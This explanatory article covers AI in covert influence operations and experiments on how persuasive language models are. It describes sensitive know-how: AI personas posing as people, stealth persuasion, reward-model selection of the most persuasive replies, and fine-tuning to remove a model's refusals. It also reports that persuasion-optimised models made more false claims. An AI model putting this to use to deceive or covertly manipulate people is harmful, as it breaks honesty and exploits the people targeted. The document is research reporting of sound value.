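# AI persuasion and relationship-building in influence operations by governments and companies

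## What is an influence operation, and where does AI enter it?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a group of people believe or do, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and companies run them, and some firms sell them as a service. Since the early 2020s, the people who run them have been able to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The operator is the person or organisation that directs the AI and chooses the goal, and the target is the person or audience the operator wants to influence.

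A small-town dispute illustrates the other basic terms. Suppose a developer wants a town to approve a shopping centre. At a public meeting, the developer's spokesman argues that it will bring two hundred jobs. This is persuasion, which means changing beliefs or actions through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. A canvasser then falsely tells an anxious pensioner that the local clinic will close if the plan fails. This is manipulation, a kind of persuasion that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. In the town's Facebook group, a publicity firm praises the plan while posing as "Margaret", a retired nurse. Margaret is a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a style of writing. If the firm added forty more personas and sent a batch of fake letters to the local paper, that would be astroturfing (after a brand of artificial grass),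 which means faking spontaneous public support or opposition. The whole campaign is a small influence operation if it hides the developer's role.

Researchers disagree about whether secrecy belongs in the definition. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, a Brookings Institution paper, counts only efforts that rely "in part or in whole on covert activity". *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's maker, Anthropic, says operators "typically" conceal where the activity comes from. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) defines the term by the deliberate attempt to sway public opinion and decisions, and doesn't mention secrecy. Anthropic's looser wording fits practice better, because the same material often travels both openly and covertly. In one of Anthropic's cases, a contractor wrote articles for Sputnik, which is openly Russian state media, and also supplied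 a Telegram channel that passed for independent.

An operation also doesn't need a foreign government behind it. Anthropic's nine cases include a pro-government operator in Kenya who prepared fake grassroots posts for the country's own 2027 election, an opposition movement in exile, and a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and changed political sides depending on who was paying. Hiring such a firm gives clients deniability and lets them run operations they could not build themselves. Technology companies can also be operators. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy used generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

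### Three uses of a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes an essay or holds a conversation by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it. A deployer, meaning whoever builds a service on the model, can direct it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. These instructions can give the model a name, a tone, or a position to defend. Post-training changes the model itself, by training a finished model further on chosen examples or with rewards for the desired kind of answer until it behaves that way without any instruction.

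An operator can do a lot with instructions alone. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had the same model argue for transgender people's access to restrooms with some participants and against a higher minimum wage with others.

In most published cases, operators use AI to produce posts, articles and whole personas, which they place on platforms they don't own. The target reads the result without interacting with the AI. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shut down an Iranian network in October 2026 that had created seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. Anthropic found operators using Claude for more routine work, such as target databases, employment contracts that demanded editorial loyalty, and scoring sheets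 to rank their own staff.

An operator can also let the model talk to the target directly. The AI may argue openly for a position (overt persuasion) or slip arguments into conversations about other things (stealth persuasion). It may disclose that it is an AI or pose as a person, perhaps one who befriends the target over weeks. Because targets reveal information about themselves as they talk, the model can also tailor its messages closely to each person (personalisation).

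Finally, an operator can slant the answers that an existing assistant gives when people ask about topics such as taxes or a war. The company that runs the assistant can do this through the system prompt or post-training. Outsiders lack those tools, but they can fill the web with material for the assistant to find. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, noted that language models occasionally link directly to websites that belong to foreign information operations.

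### What operators did before, and what AI makes easier

Before language models, operators pursued all of these aims with human staff. Swed and Giemza describe how Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election used hundreds of workers at a "troll farm" in St Petersburg to run bots and fake accounts. The troll farm was the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Nimmo reports that it posted over nine million tweets between 2014 and 2017, more of them in Russian than in English, and counted its workers' daily posts and comments.

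Scripted bots were cheaper than staff, but they could only repeat the same messages. In 2017, one Polish operation produced 15,000 tweets within minutes, but it failed to catch on and the tweets stopped within a couple of hours. Operators tailored messages more closely through demographic targeting, which meant sorting people into groups and writing for each group. In 2019, for example, the IRA's Instagram accounts addressed supporters of Black Lives Matter and supporters of the police separately.

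Reusing text saved operators labour but also exposed them. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) states that repetitive patterns gave away the older bot farms. Nimmo gives the example of an Iranian operation in 2020 that misspelled "U.S. Navy" as "U.S. navay". Researchers could follow the typo to every place where someone had pasted the text.

AI most clearly eases the limit set by labour. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. AI also eases the limit set by language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that wrote both with and without ChatGPT. An article made without it called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. For its English social media comments, the same campaign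 used ChatGPT, with instructions to hide any sign of a Russian author. Conversation has also become very cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about five cents per chat to use the model.

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, predicted much of this, including lower costs, more actors able to afford an operation, and text varied enough to evade detection methods that look for copied text. Progress in quality is harder to judge. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, noted that researchers had expected more sophisticated operations, but found mainly gains in speed and scale in the cases they reviewed. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, wrote that AI could raise quality as well as quantity, but left open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

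One reason for the doubt is that AI does not make people notice a message. Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, told LAist in 2024 that an operator can generate the content, but without a credible way to land it in front of people, "you're going to struggle getting it across". Political scientists split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and a cheap supply of text helps little with the first. Chen and colleagues tried to pay for that step by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for chatting about politics with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 typed at least two messages. Each conversation, counting those in which the user typed only one message, cost $2.64, nearly all of it for advertising and gift cards.

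Anthropic's cases suggest the same. Most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement, and the widest reach came where state broadcasters already had an audience. A slanted assistant also has this advantage, because people come to it by choice.

### How researchers measure an effect

Experiments give the cleanest measure of persuasion. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, expose them to a persuasive message, and ask again. Answers can also change because of the news or because the first questionnaire made people think, so researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group that gets no persuasive message. They measure the effect as the difference between the groups.

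Chen and colleagues' first experiment had 5,198 participants. The control group watched a video on an unrelated subject, while others talked with a chatbot or watched a man argue for a policy on immigrants' college fees. Everyone then rated three policy statements on a five-point scale, and 3,412 participants rated them again five weeks later.

Results usually come in percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between two percentages, or between two averages on a 0 to 100 scale. If 40% of the control group and 45% of the chatbot group support a policy, the effect is 5 pp. (It is not 5%: support is an eighth higher.) When studies use different scales, researchers turn to the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and divide by it:

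effect in SD = (average of the persuaded group − average of the control group) ÷ SD

If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 25, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.25, a shift of 0.25 points is also 0.2 SD.

The measured effect of a persuasive message depends heavily on when researchers ask and what they ask. The chatbot in that first experiment raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, but by only about 5 at the follow-up. Some evaluations ask raters how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring attitude change. This is a poor substitute, because Chen and colleagues point to earlier research in which perceived and actual effects rarely matched.

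People also don't always act on their attitudes. It is easy to agree with a statement and then stay at home on election day. This is why Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted real donations to a charity rather than relying on opinions alone. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) accepts only a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened anyway, as rigorous evidence of digital influence. That standard seems too strict for operations that aim only to change beliefs, but it is a fair warning against treating view and share counts as effects.

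Even a well-measured effect may shrink outside the study, where people aren't paid to concentrate. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an effect measured in a survey experiment would remain if the message ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators of a live operation have no control group, and they usually find the operation when it is well under way. Many other things also affect opinion on large political questions. In addition, investigators often do not know what the operator wanted. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. One was against an Islamic centre, and its participants were invited to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was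 hurt. Nimmo at first considered this a Russian success, but later pointed out that nobody can say whether it was without knowing the aim.

Nimmo's answer was to track how far the content travels and leave opinion aside. An operator plants a message at an "insertion point", such as one community on one platform. A "breakout moment" comes when people outside the operation carry the message somewhere new. Counting insertion points and breakout moments gives six categories, shown here with Nimmo's examples.

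| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | The Polish burst of 15,000 tweets |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose accounts got reactions only from one another |
| Three | It breaks out on several platforms but not into mainstream media | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
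| Four | Mainstream media carry it | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding tweets from two IRA accounts in 2017 |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior party officials resigned |

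A rating describes an operation at one point in time, and later ratings can be lower. The IRA reached the top of the scale in 2016, but by October 2019 it was down to a single platform. Hostile coverage also counts as breakout because it still introduces the message to new people. The scale measures potential impact, so the Houston rallies rank as Category Six because of the firearms, regardless of how many people attended.

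Anthropic and OpenAI both rate the operations they find on the scale. Anthropic put the French agency's network in Category Two, and OpenAI put the "Svetofor" campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

Nimmo's scale suits operations that need to reach many people, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that some do not. A persona that wins the trust of twenty parliamentary aides might never leave Category One, and a slanted AI assistant can influence its users without posting anything. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, how fake accounts integrate into communities, and information inside the models themselves. Anthropic had called for something similar in April 2025, though its 2026 ratings still use Nimmo's six categories.

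## Are language models better persuaders than people?

Trusted personas and slanted assistants both influence people through conversation, so their danger depends partly on how well language models argue. In the largest head-to-head test so far, leading models changed opinions more than every group of human persuaders they faced, including champion debaters. Experiments with older models mostly found that models and people were about equally persuasive. Most of the opinion change fades within months, whether a model or a person caused it.

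### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers against AI

Hackenburg and colleagues ran that test as four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant answered three questions rating a British policy position from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired the participant with an AI or a human persuader who was online, without revealing which. The two took turns typing, usually for six rounds and about 14 minutes, and the participant answered the same questions again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

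The human persuaders differed a lot in skill. The laypeople were ordinary members of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The tournament winners were the top performers among 1,154 Prolific members after four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

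| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no preparation | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 in bonuses per conversation, prizes up to £1,000, three hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 in bonuses per conversation, prizes up to £1,000, their own choice of topics, eight hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
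| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, topics a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

To see what the last two columns mean, suppose the control group's final agreement averages 50 out of 100. People who talked with a debater would average 58.3, and people who talked with an AI would average 4.6 points more, or 62.9. The AI's effect would be about 12.9 points, roughly one and a half times the debaters' effect and almost three times the laypeople's.

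An average could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's. The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policy topics, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

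### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Perhaps the debaters could match the AI if they learned from it. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation.

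The debaters did change their style. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, while the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

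Slowing the AI down made a much bigger difference. Debaters had averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI with roughly the debaters' length and speed. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the team adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average to the target of 51 words. The slowed AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

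When the AI was limited to shorter, slower replies, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points. Under those limits, it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion. Its advantage at full speed came from how much more it could say in the same conversation, about 37 checkable claims compared with about 12 when slowed. The test changed length and speed together, so it's unclear which matters more.

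Influence operators who openly deploy a chatbot have no reason to slow it down, but those who pass it off as a person do, because nobody types 300 words in a second and participants rated the slowed version as more human-like. Disguising the AI may therefore remove much of its advantage over a skilled human. It would still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and the operator could run thousands of copies.

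### Real money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

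Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or about 7p per person. The AI raised them by 21.3 points, or about 21p. Its lead over the canvassers was 14.7 points, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1. More people gave something after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more. These figures come from the November 2026 revision of the paper. Coverage from the time of the June version, such as Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*, uses that version's lead of 10.8 points.

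The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond questionnaires. Still, giving away part of a £1 windfall is easy, and the canvassers had to type, although their experience is in talking to people face to face.

### Voters in three elections

Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100, chatted with a bot that supported a randomly chosen candidate, and then rated their preference again. They knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

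The chatbots had small effects on American voters. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a summary from Cornell University, reports that the bot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the bot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the bot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

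The supplementary data from Lin and colleagues give averages for everyone, including people who already liked the bot's candidate.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two candidates' bots, immediately after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points |

The gaps in the Canadian and Polish results compare people who talked to one candidate's bot with people who talked to the other's, so they add together the effects of persuasion in opposite directions. Hackenburg's 12.9 points measure the effect of persuasion in one direction, relative to a neutral conversation. The gaps are therefore less similar to that figure than they look.

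The chats also changed how people said they would vote. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after a chat with a bot arguing for Carney than after a chat with one arguing for Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the equivalent difference for Harris was 3.1 points.

A smaller experiment, with about 500 people, tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Strong opponents who talked with a bot in favour ended up 14.8 points more supportive than opponents in a control group. Strong supporters who talked with a bot against it moved only 5.6 points the other way. Among people with less extreme views, those who talked with the bot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with the bot against. The results probably differed from those for the presidential race because few people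 had spent years forming an opinion on psychedelics. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the topic.

None of these voters talked with a human campaigner, so the study can't show whether language models persuade better than people. Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the psychologist Sacha Altay compares the effects to those of experts talking with people one on one. Both comparisons take their human results from other studies. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such comparisons are unreliable because participants and settings differ too much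 between studies.

### Why older comparisons found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined 12 direct comparisons between AI and human persuaders into one estimate, using seven studies with 17,422 participants. The AI's average lead was 0.02 standard deviations (SD), with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have an SD of 25, a lead of 0.02 SD is half a point. On the same assumption, the AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters would be about 0.18 SD.

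Results varied across the pooled studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. The average also reflects older technology, since the search for studies ended in May 2025 and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which predate GPT-4. In seven comparisons, participants read a single message, so the model couldn't answer objections or bring up more material during a conversation, which the later experiments found to be its strengths. Two comparisons measured only how effective people thought the message was, not whether it changed their opinions.

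The human persuaders varied just as much. Nearly half of the participants came from the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the "human persuader" was a video. One video was a three-minute clip of a teacher talking about talented students who could not afford college, which the researchers chose because it had worked very well in earlier research. The others were real campaign advertisements. Claude tied with the teacher and did no better than the advertisements. This comparison is useful for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, but it differs from a comparison with a person who types replies.

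Even an older model could out-persuade paid humans who argued live. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose one of two answers. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was about three percentage points when it argued for the right answer and ten when it argued for the wrong one. The meta-analysis includes this study, but results favouring humans offset it.

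Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. With the other factors held constant, language models did about half a standard deviation worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations. That fits the later evidence, but the calculation estimates five factors from only 12 data points. It also implies that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

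The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on newer models. They again compared chatbots with short campaign videos, and this time the chatbots were more persuasive. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower in-state college fees, compared with 13.5 for the video. All four models in the comparison were more persuasive than the video, including the weakest, Grok 4. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, but a technical fault had left that video blank, so the researchers used its effect from their earlier study.

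The gain may not be entirely due to the newer models. The chatbots also had different instructions and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, up from 281 in the comparable 2025 experiment. Some of the gain may come from the additional text.

An experiment by Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, is consistent with this. It compared how well GPT-4o, human persuaders who could earn a $1 bonus, and a page of plain text moderated people's views on immigration. Each reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points, with no detectable difference between them. Hackenburg's team also used a version of GPT-4o, among other models, but found that AI was clearly more persuasive. The obvious difference is that in Walter's experiment, the human persuaders and the text drew on the same list of arguments as the AI.

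The meta-analysis and the expert-humans study can both be right. Older models writing single messages were about as persuasive as people, but recent models are more persuasive when they can write a lot in a live conversation. The newer study is better evidence of what an operator could do with a chatbot now.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero and left the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it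 participants donated.

More of the persuasive effect lasts over shorter periods. At the five-week follow-up by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot and the teacher's video had each kept a little over half of their effect, averaged over all three policy questions. Walter re-contacted people a month after an earlier experiment on aid to Ukraine and disguised the survey as an unrelated study, so that they wouldn't give the answers they thought the researcher expected. The effect was still present, but its size is less certain because the comparison group had talked with a bot that tried to strengthen their existing opinions.

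The voter experiments are less clear about whether persuasion lasts than their coverage suggests. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study by Lin and colleagues, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the American effect remained after a month, and take this as an answer to critics who thought the shifts were fleeting. That figure comes from checking whether the people who moved most during the chat were still furthest from their starting point later. It falls to a quarter if everyone who skipped the follow-up is assumed to have returned to their old view. When Lin and colleagues compared the groups assigned to the two bots a month later, the remaining difference in candidate preference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The initial effect was small, so this could mean that it had vanished or that the study had too few people to detect it.

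An operator could respond to fading effects by reaching people just before they vote or donate, or by talking with them repeatedly. Little is known about whether repetition works. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude's influence declined over successive questions while the humans' did not, but Claude was arguing for the wrong answer half the time and people may have noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that persuasion during everyday chatbot use changed political views little.

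### Outside the study, and with an opponent

All of these conversations were written, between strangers, and with people who had signed up and were paid, and each of these conditions could matter. A doctor or an old friend starts with trust that a stranger lacks, and a voice or a face may help a human persuader more than it helps a machine. The chat software in the expert-humans study also blocked pasting and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. These limits kept AI-written text out of the human side, but a real campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would reply faster.

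An operator would find participants' willingness to talk the hardest condition to reproduce. Fourteen minutes is a long time to discuss politics with a stranger. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside an experiment.

Real campaigns also have opponents. In the expert-humans study, each participant heard one persuader argue one side without interruption. This may have put the debaters at a disadvantage, since they train to rebut another speaker. Lin and colleagues showed that bots can move voters in either direction, but each voter heard only one side. There seems to be no published experiment in which the same person hears capable AIs argue both sides. The effects might cancel out, but the American results give some reason to doubt that they would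 do so exactly, because the pro-Harris bot moved Trump supporters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump bot moved Harris supporters.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if opposing campaigns depend on the same few models, the companies that build those models gain influence over the contest, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. The companies would have this influence even if the campaigns were evenly matched.

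## What makes an AI's arguments persuasive?

A model's maker can change how well it argues, as well as which positions it may argue for. An operator who only writes the model's instructions can also change how well it argues. In the experiments so far, the models that changed opinions most were usually those that made the most factual claims in a conversation. Personal details about the target helped only a little. The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Facts were less useful for getting people to act than for changing their opinions.

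### How much each lever adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared several possible sources of persuasiveness. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Participants rated a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. They could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and its access to personal information to estimate how much each contributed.

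| Lever | What the researchers compared | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, against reading a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |
| Scale | Models that differ tenfold in the computing power behind their training | 1.6 pp |
| Developer's post-training | The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, against the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| Post-training for persuasion | Two of Meta's Llama models, with and without a second model that picks their replies | 2.3 pp |
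| Instructions | An instruction to give facts and evidence, against a plain instruction to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
| Personalisation | Models with and without information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

The largest relative gains in persuasiveness were 51% from post-training and 27% from instructions. The 27% gain was 2.3 points in absolute terms, from 8.3 with the plain instruction to 10.6 with the best one.

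Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each developer post-trains in its own undisclosed way, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5, although OpenAI probably used about five times as much computing power to train GPT-4.5. The role of size affects who can hold this power, because if it were the main factor, the most persuasive AI would belong to whoever could afford the largest model.

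The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions, most of them from research on how people persuade one another. The instruction to give information worked best. Two well-known techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which ties a position to the target's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the target's views at length before arguing. Both have worked for human canvassers. They may fail for an AI because people don't believe it feels real sympathy, so the result is weak evidence about how well they work between people.

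### How a model comes to pick the persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In the first, they trained the Llama models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, so that the models would imitate them. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The second method worked by selection:

1. The researchers gathered 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after.
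2. They used these records to train a second model, called a reward model. It reads a conversation up to a given point and predicts how persuasive a proposed next reply will be.
3. In a new conversation, the model that does the talking drafts at least 12 different replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scores all the drafts, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

This method doesn't change the model that writes the drafts. The gain comes from discarding the weaker ones. Selection added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models, perhaps because their drafts seem to resemble one another more, which leaves less to choose from.

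Using a reward model to select responses made the smaller Llama model, which anyone can download, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could therefore get a highly persuasive model without going through a company that might refuse or notice. But the reward model needs tens of thousands of measurements of opinion change, and these are harder to get. Someone who runs fake accounts can count likes and replies but rarely learns whether a reader's opinion changed.

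A later experiment suggests the opposite about which method works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, which reduced its remaining tendency to refuse requests for persuasive text. Then they trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally to prefer the better of two arguments for the same claim. In the experiment, 835 people read texts on ten American controversies. Imitation training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, while preference training added almost nothing.

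The two results may be compatible. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably argues badly and has more to gain from good examples. The final stage also changed the model itself, whereas the reward model only filtered a model's drafts. But in the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, texts by GPT-4 had no more effect than neutral texts, which is hard to reconcile with the many experiments in which similar models changed opinions. For that reason, and because it was far smaller, the experiment is weaker evidence than the levers study.

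### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked what the successful methods had in common. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to give information, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

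This is good evidence that dense replies persuade people, but weaker evidence that the facts themselves are the cause, because the researchers randomised the AI's instructions and not the number of claims it made. An instruction to inform may also make replies longer or more confident in tone. The test that slowed and shortened the AI's replies has the same weakness, since it cut words and claims together.

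The AI's manner may also make its arguments persuasive. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had older models, such as GPT-3.5, answer posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every reply contained some expression of trust in the poster. In 83% of cases, paid raters thought the AI's reply was more likely to change the poster's view than a human reply that had actually changed it. However, the raters were guessing what would persuade someone else. In experiments reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

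An AI fact-checker with web access, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the levers study as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to give information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The developer's post-training that had made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive also made it 12.5 points less accurate. Reply selection made the Llama models 2.2 points less accurate. Imitation training, which had not made them more persuasive, made them 4.9 points more accurate.

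The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are not what makes the arguments persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to inform. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, perhaps because a model that must keep producing facts runs short of accurate ones. However, the direct test was a mild one, since the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

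Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive an AI would be if an operator combined all the methods of making it more persuasive. They didn't build such an AI, but based their estimate on the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and instructions looked most promising. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.1. The conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average condition, or roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. All of the models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more accurate when they argue this way.

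### Does it help to know the target?

Fears about personalised persuasion became widespread after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used personal profiles to sway votes in 2016. Language models remove one practical obstacle to personalisation, the cost of writing a different message for each person. Researchers still disagree about whether personalised messages persuade people better than generic ones.

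Several studies suggest that messages are more persuasive when they are tailored to the reader. In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*) found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they suited the reader's psychological profile. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*) found that people considered political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality, but they did not measure whether opinions changed.

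In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with either a person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents had demographic information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than human opponents without it in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. This comparison replaces a person with an AI and also adds personal data, so it can't isolate the effect of personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues nevertheless cite it as confirmation that personalisation is decisive.

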